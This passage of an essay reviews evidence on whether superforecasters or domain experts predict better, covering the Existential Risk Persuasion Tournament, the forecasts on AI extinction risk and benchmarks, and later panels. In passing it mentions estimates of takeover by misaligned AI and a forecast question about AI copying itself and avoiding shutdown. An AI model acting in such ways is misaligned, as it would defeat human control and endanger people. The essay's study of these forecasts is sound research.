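Leech and Yagudin thought there was a 33% chance that an expert with basic training who forecasts regularly can match the best forecasters. Sell and colleagues' contest offers some support, since five people with health backgrounds reached the top ten without being vetted by Hypermind. Practice also seems to help. McAndrew and Reich's experts underestimated the next week's cases by 51% on average in their first four surveys, but overestimated them by only 2.5% on average in the later surveys. By then they had begun to receive weekly feedback, although better testing data must also have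 made the task easier.

A few experts can evidently reach the top quickly, but they were rare in the same contest. The five came from roughly 375 unvetted participants with health backgrounds, who had all volunteered to forecast, and the median participant did no better than chance.

Another obstacle is that willingness to forecast regularly may be the scarcest of the three ingredients in the authors' recipe. A smaller study, *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* (Davies and Ferris, 2022), ran two COVID-19 tournaments for doctors and others training in public health in the English East Midlands. Seventeen people entered the first, but only nine returned for the second, and nobody new joined. Most participants beat the benchmark in both tournaments, which is encouraging but far from matching elite forecasters.

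Identifying elite forecasters is also hard. Atanasov and colleagues note that it takes thousands of people, hundreds of questions and several years. After a short contest, some of the people at the top of the leaderboard will have been lucky. In October 2022 Yagudin quoted a new paper which found that forecasters' self-reported expertise did little to predict who would be consistently accurate. Their belief updating and their scores on fluid intelligence tests were more promising predictors. The evidence fits the authors' 33% fairly well if the claim is about the typical expert, but would justify a higher figure if it is only about a few keen experts.

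### The 2023 restatement

The Institute for Progress essay, published a year after the review, concludes that top forecasters have a small average advantage over both experts and markets in the fields researchers have studied, and that combining methods is probably best. Leech described the essay as an elaboration of the review.

Much of the essay's case for forecasters does not depend on that advantage. Forecasters have public track records, so a policymaker can find the best ones, but the best experts are much harder to identify. In practice, the choice may be between a top forecaster and an average expert. Forecasters also have more time to answer large numbers of questions and less reason to slant their answers to protect an employer. However, experts can explain why something will happen and what to do about it, which may be more useful than a probability. The essay also gives an example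 of forecasters doing badly. In early December 2021, US intelligence began warning of a "notable" risk that Russia would invade Ukraine, but Metaculus users did not put the chance above 50% until mid-February 2022.

Some evidence supports the advice to combine sources. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, self-described experts and non-experts did better together than either group did alone, although each group had only about ten people. McAndrew, Codi and colleagues found that adding human forecasts to computer models improved predictions of cases but generally not of deaths. Combining sources is sensible for someone who can't tell in advance which source will be best, though it does not always beat the best single source.

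The 2023 essay goes further than the 2022 review on the size of the forecasters' advantage. The review said that forecasters and health professionals had performed similarly in the best study. The essay says there are good grounds for thinking that the best forecasters beat experts with no training in probabilistic forecasting by at least 10%. That comparison is more favourable to the forecasters, because it pits the best of them against untrained experts, and the claim may well be true. But the essay doesn't show where the 10% comes from. The two gaps it measures between crowds of forecasters and experts are 3% in the disease contest and a statistically insignificant 10% in the intelligence markets. A footnote in the essay is much closer to the review, saying there is not enough data to be confident about the relative predictive value of experts and generalist forecasters.

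## Do the findings apply to forecasts about AI?

None of the comparisons the review covered concerned AI, so its advice to use machine-learning specialists as forecasters was a conjecture. Later results give it some support. In a tournament that began three months after the review, superforecasters underestimated AI progress even more than domain experts did. But neither group did well, and their scores on short-run questions are weak evidence about the risk of human extinction, which most people in this debate wanted to know about.

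### The review's advice

Leech and Yagudin gave three reasons for turning to machine-learning practitioners who enjoy forecasting, an idea in which they had only 40% confidence:

- Forecasters need some technical knowledge to predict scaling laws (the regular way models improve with more computing power and data) or the new abilities that emerge in larger models.
- It is unclear whether generalists beat experts even in fields that are easier for outsiders to follow.
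- Machine-learning researchers might be less averse to forecasting projects if the forecasters were their colleagues, and organisers could still pick the ones who performed best.

Only the point about technical knowledge suggests that AI experts would be more accurate, and the review has no data on it. Doubt about generalists is a reason not to prefer them, but it isn't evidence that anyone else is more accurate. The hope of winning over researchers concerns their cooperation and has no bearing on who forecasts better.

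Choosing experts by their performance is probably the most useful part of the proposal. Christian Ruhl similarly argued in the comments that much of the promise of forecasting platforms is that they can identify good experts more reliably than a PhD does. A tournament could show which experts to listen to, whether or not experts as a group beat generalists.

### An eightfold disagreement about extinction

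The question became pressing when superforecasters and domain experts disagreed about AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Participants forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and disease, and could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cut the human population below 5,000 by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%, according to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 2.13% and 12%.

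The same summary's introduction swaps the sizes of the two groups, giving 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The original report, quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, gives 80 experts, including 32 in AI. There were 169 participants, which leaves 89 superforecasters. The summary's own table confirms this, because 88 superforecasters answered the question on AI extinction. Only 29 AI experts answered it, so the 3% comes from a fairly small group.

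Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion.

### The 2023 argument for following the superforecasters

In 2023, a poster on the EA Forum argued that everybody should revise their views on AI risk because Tetlock's earlier work had shown that superforecasters were significantly better than domain experts. A reply cited Leech and Yagudin's review and repeated its point that the intelligence study had been an unequal comparison.

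That is a fair account of the review. The same discussion also included a looser version, which misdescribed both groups by saying that the study had compared individual experts with an aggregate of superforecasters.

Other objections concerned the tournament's experts. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement were already worried about AI, so the tournament may have attracted experts with unusually high estimates. Dropout may have made this worse. One reader commented on the institute's announcement that 51% of experts had dropped out, against 19% of superforecasters, and suggested that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. The experts' 3% therefore shouldn't be read as the typical view of AI researchers, which could well be lower. These objections weaken the case for trusting the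 experts' estimate, but they don't make the superforecasters' estimate more accurate.

Both groups' answers may also have depended on how the organisers asked the questions. Participants saw a list of earlier estimates of AI risk, mostly around 5%, and some readers suspected that the experts had anchored on it. The public's estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question asked for odds instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less vulnerable to such effects, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but the effect on the public was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter for the participants' answers.

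The poster's argument also assumed that skilled forecasters agree. Samotsvety, the group Yagudin co-led, had given a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) by 2100. A takeover need not kill everyone, so this isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38%, but it does show that forecasters with strong records don't always give low estimates of AI risk. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guessed that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the question and had more technical expertise. If so, they had roughly the combination that Leech and Yagudin recommended.

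Some evidence supported the superforecasters. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet, so the XPT rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say about the long-run questions. Superforecasters were better at this than experts, and within both groups the best predictors gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts in the top fifth on this measure, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts overall.

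That top fifth was five people, though. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, since both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts'. The institute and Hadshar acknowledge that this may only mean superforecasters are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

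By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, released that September, found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. The tournament's most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant.

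On AI, the two groups were much further apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to four outcomes that came about:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
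| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The last column shows how strongly each result favours the experts. Someone who started with even odds on which group is the better guide to AI progress would favour the experts by 2.3 to 1 after the MATH result, because the experts had given that result 2.3 times the probability the forecasters had. If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1.

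The four outcomes were not independent, because they all depended on how quickly AI improved. A forecaster who expected slow progress would have missed all four for the same reason. If the outcomes always occurred together, they would count as one observation, and the odds would be only about 3 to 1. The right odds are between 3 to 1 and 65 to 1, and I would not put much weight on anything near the top of that range.

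 The overlap between the questions is too large for that.

The experts' forecasts were also poor. The experts gave the Olympiad result less than a 9% chance, and even the best of their four forecasts was below 50%.

Superforecasters came closer than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which made them more accurate on climate but less accurate on AI. This may partly explain why the two groups were equally accurate overall. The experts' better results on AI could therefore reflect a general tendency to expect faster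 change, as well as a better understanding of AI.

Two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend, beat the individual forecasters in both groups. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the gap between superforecasters and experts, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend. For questions like these, combining forecasts or extending the trend would have improved accuracy more than choosing between superforecasters and experts.

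### What the scores say about extinction

The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and views on any of the long-run risks, even though AI progressed faster than forecast, which might be expected to favor the people who worried most about it. Most of those questions had nothing to do with AI, so the result is weak evidence about whose view of AI risk is right. It does rule out the argument that everyone else should adopt low estimates because the best forecasters in the tournament gave them.

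Underestimating AI progress could still have made the superforecasters' extinction estimates too low. A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much. Respondents estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Their medians rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters and from 2% to 6% among AI experts. The experts' median was still six times as high, so faster timelines would remove only a small part of the disagreement.

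*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks in spring 2023, the participants read background material, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

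During the study, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The study counted both extinction and an irreversible collapse of civilisation as existential catastrophes. The debate did not cause all of this small movement. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

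The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of their disagreement. Both thought AI would probably surpass humans at most economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group, but they disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. When the researchers asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned group.

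The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the groups' views closer. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points between the groups by only about 1.2 points. So even perfect forecasts about the next few years would leave most of this dispute unsettled.

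The study can't show which kind of person forecasts AI better, because the organisers picked people who already disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had referred the experts who were concerned about AI. The two groups were much closer over longer periods. The median forecast for severe harm from AI within a thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group.

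### The case against deferring

In a later thread on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, the opening post claimed that superforecasters' views on AI should hardly change anyone's mind. The writer listed four good reasons to defer to somebody: a record of success in the exact field, strong selection for correct beliefs, a habit of making sound arguments, and much greater intelligence combined with honesty. The writer argued that none of these reasons applies to superforecasters on AI. They had repeatedly underestimated benchmark results, and those the writer had met seemed sensible but knew little about AI.

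The benchmark record is the strongest part of this case, and the XPT results support it. The personal impressions are much weaker evidence, because the writer had talked to only a few superforecasters. The writer also doubted that superforecasters would have predicted real-world effects such as AI companies' revenue, but knew of no systematic forecasts that could test this.

One supporter reposted a March 2024 comment that cited Arb's review. The commenter argued that the value of expertise depends on how specialised and complex a question is. In the commenter's view, chess experts would clearly beat superforecasters at predicting the best move in a game, geopolitics is closer to what superforecasters are good at, and it is unclear where long-term AI forecasts fall between the two. The commenter also guessed that 30–60% of full-time AI safety staff could become superforecasters if they put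 in the time. This is similar to the review's suggestion that the bar for top forecasters may be low, and nobody has tested either claim.

The comment accurately cited the review for a lack of good evidence. It also said that the review had "debunked" the claim that superforecasters beat intelligence experts, which goes too far. Leech and Yagudin showed only that the usual source for the claim did not establish it, not that the claim was false.

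The commenter who wrote the best reply in the thread agreed that the benchmark misses should lower people's trust in superforecasters on AI, but asked by how much. Forecasting AI's effects also requires knowing about regulation and how quickly businesses adopt new technology, and no one has a proven record across all of these. A person who predicted benchmark scores well may have no special insight into whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The commenter proposed starting from the superforecasters' view and moving towards the views of experts with better records as evidence came in.

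The point about a limited update is right, and the small number of overlapping AI outcomes in the XPT strengthens it. Using superforecasters as the starting point is harder to defend, because it makes sense only if they have a general advantage over experts, and Leech and Yagudin found little evidence of one. Critics of superforecasters can't cite the review as support for experts, though, because failing to find an advantage for generalists doesn't prove that experts have one. On AI progress, the XPT's four outcomes are better evidence for the critics than anything in the review.

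### Newer forecasts

By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than experts did on some important questions. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys both groups regularly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society about twice as much as experts had, though from a lower starting level.

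It's too early to tell from these forecasts which group is more accurate, but one forecast has had an early test. The panel predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert would need. This time the two groups gave almost the same answer, with a median of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Progress was again running ahead of what most forecasters seem to have expected.

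Superforecasters' and experts' views on harm have also moved closer on at least one question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert. For a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100, the experts' median was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if rapidly. Both figures are below the 12% that AI experts gave in the XPT without any assumption about speed. That fits the suspicion that the XPT recruited unusually worried experts, though the four years between the panels could also explain the difference.

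Scores from other projects do not separate top forecasters from domain experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right or fairly close on four benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Its author guessed that some respondents had not extended the existing trend, a simple method that beat individual forecasters in the XPT.
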